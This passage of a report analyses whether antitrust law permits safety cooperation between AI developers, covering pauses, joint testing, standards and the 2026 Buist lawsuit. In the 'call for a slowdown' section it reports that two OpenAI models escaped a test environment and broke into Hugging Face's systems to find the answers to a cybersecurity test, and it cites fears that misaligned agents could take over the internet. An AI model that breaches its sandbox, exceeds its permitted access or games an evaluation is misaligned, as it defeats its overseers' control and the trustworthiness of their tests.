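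The outcome can depend on whose benefits the authority counts. In the earlier example, a half-year delay was worthwhile if an accident would do more than 160,000 of harm. If buyers would suffer only a tenth of the harm and only their share counts, as in the Commission's approach, the total harm has to exceed 1.6 million. The UK's broader test would not apply here, because it covers only climate change.

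### Climate pledges and the price of coal

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest investment managers. The states alleged that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. The three had joined groups such as Climate Action 100+, whose members pledged to use their shares to cut emissions, and had voted against directors whose companies disclosed too little about climate risk. The states based their case on the investors' alleged agreement and use of their shares, so they did not need to show that the coal companies had agreed with each other.

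In August 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), he found it plausible that the firms had agreed to press for lower output, and that this had raised prices in some coal markets between 2019 and 2022. He cited the firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as part of the evidence suggesting an agreement, so their public purpose helped the plaintiffs. BlackRock called it "an absurd theory" that coal companies had conspired with their shareholders, as quoted in ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*.

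Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it may not urge companies to reduce carbon emissions, threaten to sell their shares to influence them, or belong to organizations that advocate emissions targets. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, and in March they asked the judge to reject part of it. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports their argument that losses to electricity buyers are too far removed from coal. The states' April reply was still the latest docket entry in September 2026, so no court has yet decided whether the alleged agreement existed.

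Michigan had less success with the opposite complaint, that oil companies had colluded for decades to delay the move to clean energy and had thereby raised energy prices. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the court was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused consumers to overpay.

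A claim about coordination that would reduce emissions has survived, while a claim about coordination that would increase them has failed. The two rulings concern different facts, and neither establishes what happened. Both depended largely on whether the plaintiffs could connect the conduct to prices or output.

### What the law leaves out

The table compares what mattered to the authorities with what a welfare test would add. The last row describes unproven allegations.

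| Agreement | What mattered legally | What a welfare test would also count |
|---|---|---|
| US car makers delay pollution controls | Less competition to develop technology | Smog |
| German car makers limit diesel cleaning | Less competition to exceed the legal minimum | Extra nitrogen oxides |
| Engineers ban competitive bidding | Clients cannot compare fees | Accidents and wasteful designs avoided, if any |
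| Dentists withhold x-rays | Insurers cannot get information they want | Better treatment, though nobody showed any |
| Steel makers pack a safety vote | Interested firms control the standard | Toxic fumes avoided, if any |
| Investors press for less coal | Lower output and higher prices | Cleaner air and less warming |

In the car cases, the law and a welfare test condemn the same agreements for different reasons. Antitrust law protected competition to build cleaner cars, and cleaner air was a by-product. Protecting competition has this benefit only as long as competition pushes firms toward safety. American law has no way to take the danger into account when competition does the opposite, as the engineers claimed it did.

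The coal case shows most clearly how current law differs from a welfare test. If the states prove that the investors raised coal prices, the investors probably won't be able to defend themselves by proving that they also prevented deaths from air pollution. A welfare test would have to weigh the prevented deaths against the higher prices. The agreement might still fail that test, because the investors answer to no voters and a tax on coal would be fairer.

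The law has practical reasons for refusing to weigh a public purpose against harm to competition. Rivals have a motive to exaggerate a danger, and the dentists had no evidence of the one they claimed. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it.

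Sincerity doesn't solve the problem either, since Allied Tube lost even though the jury believed part of its safety concern. Leaving the decision to someone without a stake in the market helped more. The Court told the engineers to take their argument to Congress, told the dentists that only active state supervision could have protected them, and told Allied Tube that it could lobby governments. Rivals who think competition has become dangerous may therefore campaign together for a law that restrains them all, but they may not privately agree to the same restraint while they wait for the law.

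## Which safety agreements between AI developers risk breaking antitrust law?

Most safety cooperation between AI developers is probably legal in the United States. The antitrust risk becomes serious when developers agree to limit what they build or release, and it is greatest when they agree to pause. The table lists forms of cooperation roughly in order of increasing legal risk. No court has yet decided a case about AI safety cooperation, so the last column relies on rulings about other industries.

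| Form of cooperation | What rivals learn about each other's plans | Is there an agreement? | Rule a US court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Only what the public learns | No | None under Section 1 |
| Sharing vulnerabilities and misuse reports | Little, if reports cover only the threat | Usually, to exchange information | Rule of reason |
| Testing each other's models | Little for released models, a lot for unreleased ones | Yes | Rule of reason |
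| Common safety standards | Little | Yes | Rule of reason |
| Refusing to deal with unsafe parties | Which customers or partners each will reject | Only if they decide together | Per se rule if the group is powerful, otherwise rule of reason |
| Agreed conditions for release | Whether a model is ready and has passed | Yes | Uncertain |
| Coordinated pause | What a rival's model can do, and when work stops and restarts | Depends on the version | Possibly the per se rule |

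Any of these arrangements would carry far more antitrust risk if it included terms about prices or customers. Felstead gives the example of two developers that set a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. A court would probably treat this as ordinary price fixing. It would probably take the same view of a deal in which one developer sells only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

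### Research papers and public promises

A developer that decides on its own to publish a safety method has not made an agreement with anyone, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply.

Public promises are less safe, because rivals may respond to them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, which would create an agreement. In a 2026 essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

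An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement under Section 1, but the FTC can pursue an invitation to collude under the FTC Act. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher that had used an investor call to tell its only rival how their price war could end. If rivals respond, plaintiffs may argue that the statements together form an agreement. Four subscribers to AI services make this argument in a lawsuit described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

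### Warnings about vulnerabilities and misuse

A developer that discovers a way around its model's safeguards can warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness, without mentioning prices or future products. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had warned each other about builders who ordered cement for the same job from several sellers, hoping to profit if the price rose. The Supreme Court found this legal because it protected the sellers from fraud. AI developers could similarly tell each other about an account that someone was using to plan cyberattacks, and leave each company to decide whether to close its own accounts.

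The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects some of these exchanges. It exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share signs of a cyber threat, or defenses against one, for cybersecurity purposes. A report that a model had deceived its testers might not qualify. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it for short periods, so developers have to check that it still applies.

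Where no exemption applies, the best defense is to share only what rivals need to deal with the threat. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen kinds of AI cooperation under European Union law. It explains that information is less risky to share if it is already public, combines data from several companies, or is too old to reveal what a company will do next. EU authorities generally regard information more than a year old as historic, and Hua and Belfield expect information about AI to go out of date much faster. But a safety warning is most useful when it is new and specific, so developers cannot always reduce the risk this way.

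Cooperation on cyber defense can also raise antitrust concerns. In 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had discovered thousands of software vulnerabilities. The companies could use it only to find and fix flaws in critical systems. Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, warns that sharing technical data and best practices in a private group could lead members to align their market behavior. She recommends limiting the exchange to security risks and asking the Justice Department to review it.

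### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. This revealed little about either company's plans. Testing unreleased models could catch problems before the public is exposed to them, but it would also show a rival what the developer plans to release and roughly when. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have led the companies to test only released models. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats this suggestion in comments to the federal agencies, citing his article but adding no evidence.

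Joint testing has stronger statutory protection than most safety cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, which includes testing prototypes and models. Partners that notify the federal agencies can also reduce their liability from treble to actual damages.

The Act protects only work done under a contract, so informal exchanges between engineers may not qualify. It does not cover sharing sales or price information that the research doesn't need, or agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products. Two developers could therefore rely on it to test a model together, but probably not to agree that neither will release the model if it fails the test.

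A developer's best defense is to keep the test results away from the people who plan its products. Hua and Belfield recommend using an independent institute, which can report whether a company is meeting its commitments without revealing its secrets. If only a rival has the necessary skill, a contract should restrict what the rival can do with the information. Hua and Belfield are especially wary of developers sharing records of their computing use, because computing is a major cost. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives a separate reason for caution, since teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

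### Common safety standards

Developers could agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and on what result counts as a failure. Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason, although the steel makers in *Allied Tube* lost because they had packed the vote on a standard with their own supporters.

Hua and Belfield list conditions for standards under EU law, such as open participation and voluntary use. These closely resemble the conditions in the Commission's sustainability guidelines, and meeting them would also be the best defense in an American court. Hua and Belfield found that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, published its standards and consulted the public but had no formal vote and did not explain its procedure clearly.

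One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought a standards organization could address safety concerns within current law. The joint research statute also protects such organizations, but not the companies that take part in them. A developer would still have to defend its own conduct, which would be harder if the standard set an upper limit on safety, like the German car makers' agreement on tank sizes.

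### Refusing to deal with unsafe parties

A developer can generally turn away a customer or partner it considers unsafe on its own, but if rivals agree to do so together, lawyers call it a group boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal and said it would have done so even if copying the designs had been against the law, because private companies could not enforce the law themselves.

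The Court later narrowed the per se rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a buying group does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless the group has market power or controls something the excluded firm needs to compete. The leading AI developers and their cloud-computing partners might well meet this condition if they jointly cut off a careless rival's access to computing. They would be safer sharing facts about the danger and then each deciding separately, using criteria it had already published.

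Singh thinks excluding companies from Project Glasswing could also be an illegal boycott. Google, for example, could use Anthropic's model to protect its browser, while makers of competing browsers could not. But she does not show that the members chose whom to exclude, and she notes that the selection criteria were unclear. If Anthropic alone decided who could use its model, a boycott would be hard to prove. The case would be stronger if existing members could veto new ones.

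### Agreed conditions for release

Developers might promise each other not to release any model that fails an agreed test until its safeguards have improved. A plaintiff would call what they consider a safety standard an output restriction, and if the judge agreed, the developers might lose without a chance to justify the agreement.

Their best defense would be that the condition concerns product quality. It should apply equally to everyone, and each developer should be free to release its model as soon as it passes. Customers would then get a safer product, which a court could count as a benefit to competition. The defense would be much weaker if the developers agreed on release dates or needed a rival's consent to release a model.

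Even giving rivals advance notice of a release, so that they can point out dangers before it is too late, carries some antitrust risk. Hua and Belfield consider this riskier than most exchanges of information because it reveals future products and gives competitors a chance to agree on a delay. They recommend sending the material to an independent body that applies published criteria. If research is dangerous, they suggest removing the most dangerous parts or sharing it only with trusted people, since EU authorities would ask whether a less restrictive step could achieve the same aim.

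### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Felstead describes its five steps.

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and does not publish related research.
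3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends mainly on what commits the other developers to stop at step 3. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

In the voluntary version, the developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. This carries little risk, because Section 1 does not cover independent decisions, even if each company expects the others to follow. But a court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, including conduct that would make no business sense for a company acting alone. Anthropic has said that a unilateral pause would only change who is in the lead. If several developers paused at once, a plaintiff could quote that statement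 to argue that none would have paused without assurances from the others.

In the shared-auditor version described earlier, developers make promises to the auditor instead of to each other. This resembles the hub-and-spoke arrangements in the pricing-software cases, with the auditor as the hub. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the hotels won partly because each could ignore the software's recommendations. Developers that had promised to stop when a rival's model failed could not use this defense.

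Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might at least persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied it in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), even though the colleges had limited the number of televised football games, because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. The comparison with AI is not very close, since developers can build and sell models without a joint pause.

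The contract version is the riskiest of the four. Developers promise each other directly to have their models tested, report failures and pause. A court could easily see this as competitors agreeing to reduce output, which normally falls under the per se rule. The developers could reply that judges have little experience with agreements to stop dangerous research, which is a recognized reason not to apply that rule. The car makers' smog case might have set a precedent on holding back technology, but it ended in a settlement.

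In the last version, a law requires developers to pause. Obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem largely disappears.

### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also help prove that the developers agreed to it. The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why they need these features. Suppose two developers earn 4 each if both pause, while one that keeps working during the other's pause earns 6. Let F be the penalty for breaking the agreement and q the chance of getting caught. Breaking it is then worth 6 − qF, so a developer keeps its word only if

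qF > 2.

The penalty has to be more than 2 if violations always come to light, and more than 4 if only half do. Without any verification, the chance of detection, q, is zero and no penalty is large enough.

Each part of a formal agreement to pause training gives a plaintiff evidence. The written commitment contains its terms, and notices of failed tests are communications between competitors. Inspection records can show that the developers carried out the agreement, and the penalties show that they were not free to ignore it. A tacit pause would leave much less evidence, but the developers would have little reason to trust it because they cannot watch each other's training runs the way shops watch each other's prices.

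Courts also generally refuse to enforce promises that violate antitrust law, so a developer that broke an illegal pause agreement might never have to pay the penalty. The other developers would then have created evidence against themselves without getting the protection they wanted.

### Does the risk of catastrophe change the law?

A pause could still be illegal even if it avoided the per se rule. Under *Professional Engineers*, developers probably could not justify it by arguing that competition is too dangerous. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its worst risks are catastrophic and widespread, and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale.

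This is a good economic argument. A client who hires a cheap engineer can weigh the lower fee against the risk of a bad design, but someone who might die in a pandemic started with an AI model's help has no such choice. Competition for customers does little to protect that person, because the customers may be happy with the product.

The danger AI poses to people who never use it is a weaker legal argument than policy argument for exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. A collapsing building can also kill people who never hired an engineer, yet the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for dangerous products. A greater danger gives Congress a stronger reason to act, but it does not give competitors the authority to exempt themselves. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, largely from evidence supplied by the defendants.

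Developers would have a stronger defense if they showed that an agreement benefits customers. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test helps them compare products. This argument supports joint testing and standards, and perhaps conditions for release, but it is weaker for a pause, which keeps the new product from buyers. The threat of catastrophe might persuade a judge to hear the developers' justification, but they would still need one that antitrust law recognizes.

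Even a developer with a reasonable chance of winning in court might not take the risk. If 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month convinced a court that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less, their loss would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Felstead adds that a company could face years of litigation, including cases by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

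### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

Anthropic's essay says that a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries, so it would have to be legal under several sets of rules. EU competition law can apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. Hua and Belfield put agreements to limit output or delay a launch in this category. They also warn that if several developers publicly adopted promises like OpenAI's, the Commission might see the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. In a container shipping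 investigation that ended in 2016, the Commission was concerned that carriers were using public announcements of price increases to signal their plans to each other.

EU law is more open to safety arguments than American law because of Article 101(3), the exemption for beneficial agreements described earlier. In 1994 the Commission approved a joint venture to develop car glass, partly because the glass would make driving safer.

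A pause would still have trouble qualifying for an exemption. Its members would have to prove that it makes AI safer, show that nothing milder would work, and leave enough competition in the market. Proving the safety benefit is hard because competition authorities usually expect a race between companies to improve products. Hua and Belfield call the competition requirement a catch-22, because the agreement is easier to exempt when more developers stay outside it, but then it slows the race less. Cooperation is also legally riskier when the companies are close to launching competing products. OpenAI's promise was meant for that stage, since its typical trigger was a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

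EU rules have changed since 2021, but the changes mostly do not make a pause easier. The Commission's decision against the German car makers confirmed that an agreement to hold back technology can be illegal even without proof of the agreement's effects. New rules on joint research took effect in 2023, but agreements that limit output or sales still do not qualify for automatic exemption.

The EU's Court of Justice also narrowed another possible defense. Hua and Belfield had noted that the Court once allowed a Dutch rule barring lawyers from partnerships with accountants, because the rule was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. In its 2023 *Superleague* judgment on football, the Court held that this reasoning cannot save an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. A pause agreement with that object would therefore have to meet the conditions of Article 101(3).

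The EU's AI Act removes some of the need for safety agreements between developers. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Each developer can follow these rules without making an agreement with a rival.

British law has a similar prohibition and exemption. The government can also exclude an agreement from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as it did when supermarkets coordinated supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could in principle do the same for an agreement to pause AI development.

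China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, which could easily cover a pause in AI development. It allows exemptions for joint research, common standards and public interests such as saving energy and disaster relief, but companies must show that consumers share the benefits and that the agreement does not severely restrict competition. AI safety is not listed, although developers could argue that preventing a disaster is a similar aim. If China or any other major jurisdiction blocked its developers from joining a pause, developers elsewhere might refuse to pause too.

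## Is antitrust law what stops AI developers from cooperating?

Antitrust law probably discourages some cooperation between AI developers, but rivalry explains much of why they don't cooperate more. They have tested each other's models, shared information about risks and issued a joint statement, all without an antitrust exemption. A joint slowdown is harder because it is legally risky and each developer would have to trust its rivals to keep to it. Much of the evidence that the law is an obstacle comes from people who want to change it, so it has to be compared with what the companies have done.

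### What developers and their lawyers report

The most specific evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation is testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He discussed distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Chinese labs have used deceptive accounts to distill American models on a large scale, and Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he said that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

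Rivalry does not easily explain this silence, because every member would gain from stopping the copying. A company that blocks a suspicious account protects itself only until the account's owner moves to a competitor. Each company also sees only part of the pattern, so the companies would learn more by comparing account details, network addresses and unusual behavior.

The members are also generally more cautious where the legal risk is greater. Warning each other about deceptive accounts resembles the cement makers' warnings about dishonest builders, which the Supreme Court allowed. To counter distillation, the members might jointly refuse customers, which could be a group boycott, or jointly limit new models to trusted users, which could be an output restriction.

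Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Lawyers may discourage cooperation without forbidding it, because a researcher who finds a weakness that affects other companies' models has to ask for a legal review before sharing it. The review takes time and depends on the details, so a busy researcher may not bother. Small companies also have fewer lawyers to ask. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving lawyers with less guidance to rely on.

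These witnesses are not neutral. Developers that want an exemption have a reason to blame the law, and outsiders cannot check what unnamed employees say. The Just Security article discloses that its authors advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, which would protect some safety cooperation, and it concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. But an expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey who opposed any exemption accepted that fear of legal risk could discourage cooperation that is good for competition.

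Companies' lawyers have been more cautious about antitrust law than its enforcers before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded that the law should not prevent legitimate sharing, and Congress protected such sharing by statute the next year. A large increase in sharing after that would be good evidence that legal fear had held companies back, but Just Security gives no figures.

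### Cooperation that went ahead

The Frontier Model Forum has organized several efforts to share information among its members, although Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to it. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their 2025 safety tests without an antitrust exemption, and Anthropic shared its model through Project Glasswing without one. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

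On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about advances in cryptography. They had found weaknesses and told the US government about them. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

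The statement came eleven weeks after subscribers sued both companies for allegedly coordinating in public, so the lawsuit did not deter them from acting together. This is weaker evidence about whether antitrust law would deter them from agreeing to a slowdown, because keeping dangerous findings secret takes little away from customers and the companies had already involved the government.

Some lawyers also think that existing law leaves developers more freedom than they claim. In September 2026, Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that the debate over a waiver understates how much collective safety work is possible, because several existing routes offer varying degrees of protection and oversight. The Just Security article counters that such routes are often too slow. The joint research statute generally requires a formal contract, and asking a federal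 agency for its opinion often takes months. Both views can be right, since a company may be legally free to share a warning and still fail to get its lawyers' approval in time.

### Separating the law from rivalry

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at steps a company can take alone, such as delaying a model or letting outsiders inspect its work. If developers avoid these steps, Section 1 cannot be the reason.

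| Step | Antitrust risk | Commercial cost to a developer | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 |
| Countering distillation together | Uncertain | Low, since all would benefit | Forum members had not discussed it, according to Meserole |
| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | None, if a company decides alone | Moderate | Anthropic committed to it in September 2026 |
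| Slowing down alone | None | High | Experts doubt that a company can credibly do it |
| Slowing down together | High | Lower, if everyone complies | Company leaders have discussed it in public |

Experts told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) similarly blames competition for customers and investment. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

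The law matters more once developers want to slow down together. In the earlier example, two developers earn 4 each if both pause and 2 each if neither does. Let L be the expected cost of antitrust liability for making an agreement. The agreement is worth making only if

4 − L > 2,

so L has to be less than 2. If there is a 20 percent chance of a judgment that costs each developer 15, L is 3, and they will keep racing even if they trust each other completely.

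An antitrust exemption would reduce the developers' liability, L, to zero, but they would still need inspections and penalties to deter cheating. Liability does not affect the gain from cheating, because a developer is liable for making the agreement whether or not it complies. An exemption could help indirectly by letting developers inspect each other and enforce their promises in court.

### The call for a slowdown

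On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

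Shortly before, two OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

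1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He suggested the government could mediate between the companies, or at least enable their discussions by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

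Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

Altman and Amodei seem to contradict each other, perhaps because they had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Amodei wanted legal protection for conversations that could lead to limits on progress. Altman did not specify what work OpenAI would begin. If he meant testing and outside audits, OpenAI could start with little legal risk.

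### How officials responded

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was concerned that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

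Amodei had already answered part of this objection in an August post archived by The Code. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. California's AI safety law SB 53, for example, exempts companies below a size threshold. His preferred version of pacing would likewise limit only the best models and would not restrict developers that are catching up.

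This would reduce the barrier to newcomers, but the leaders could still benefit by competing less with each other. Karpf considered Anthropic to be ahead at the time, so a slowdown that kept the leaders in the same order would have benefited Anthropic. Leaving the followers unrestricted also brings back the danger that a less careful company takes over the market while the leaders hold back.

Other officials were less definite. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that, even before Amodei's essay, senators had tried to attach a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill.

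On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

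Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Because it is not a statute, it gives the companies no antitrust exemption for their meetings. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's remark as treating the matter as settled.

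In October, the administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

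By the end of November, Amodei was focusing on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development and to pace frontier progress more generally. If a law imposed the limits, developers would not need a private agreement. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, a step it could take without asking a rival or an antitrust agency.

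### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

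The plaintiffs allege that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. Subscribers would get less for their money, even if prices stayed the same. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. They do not allege that the companies invented the safety concerns, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

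Their evidence is public statements and press reports. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

Plaintiffs first have to establish an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by rivals is not enough by itself. The plaintiffs in that case had also quoted a telephone executive's public remark about not competing in another company's territory, but the Court still found their complaint inadequate.

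The AI subscribers have more evidence, because the defendants' leaders responded directly to a proposal for coordination. Lehane's remark also suggests that three of the companies were doing more than exchanging public statements. But Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would need government support, so the defendants can argue that he was proposing a future arrangement that depended on official approval. Welcoming such a proposal is not a promise to slow down. Lehane's remark would help the plaintiffs much more if the joint work concerned the pace of development rather than testing.

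If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they must also show that it unreasonably restrained trade, which depends partly on whether the judge applies the per se rule. To collect damages, they must show that the agreement harmed them, which would mean comparing the models they received with the better ones that faster competition would have produced and putting a price on the difference. This will be difficult if progress stayed fast. OpenAI announced a wide range of new products on the day of the accord, although a company can launch products while slowing its research on more capable models. An injunction requires only a threatened injury, so the plaintiffs could seek one before the alleged slowdown had harmed them.

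As of early December 2026, the case had no reported ruling, so a judge had not yet decided whether the allegations were plausible, let alone true.

The lawsuit confirms that developers' lawyers have reason to worry. The plaintiffs needed no leaked documents or government investigation to file it, and even a weak case can be expensive to defend. The suit also discourages companies from asking openly for legal protection, because the plaintiffs are using Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against Anthropic. A cautious lawyer might advise the next chief executive to make such a request privately, which would make it harder for the public to judge.

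But the plaintiffs are challenging an alleged agreement to slow development, so their case adds little to the legal risk of sharing warnings or testing a rival's released model. The suit also did not stop the defendants from making further joint commitments. Eleven days after the plaintiffs sued, executives of all four companies signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

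## What legal rules could admit safety cooperation and keep out cartels?

A rule that protects safety cooperation has to shield developers from lawsuits by subscribers and states as well as by the federal agencies, without protecting those that use safety as a pretext for raising prices. Agency guidance is the simplest option, but it restrains only the federal agencies. Full protection from all of these plaintiffs requires a new statute or the president's approval.

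| Instrument | How fast it works | Whose lawsuits it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | As fast as the agencies write it | The federal agencies' own | Private and state lawsuits |
| Business review letter | Often months | In practice, only the Justice Department's | Anything outside the plan described |
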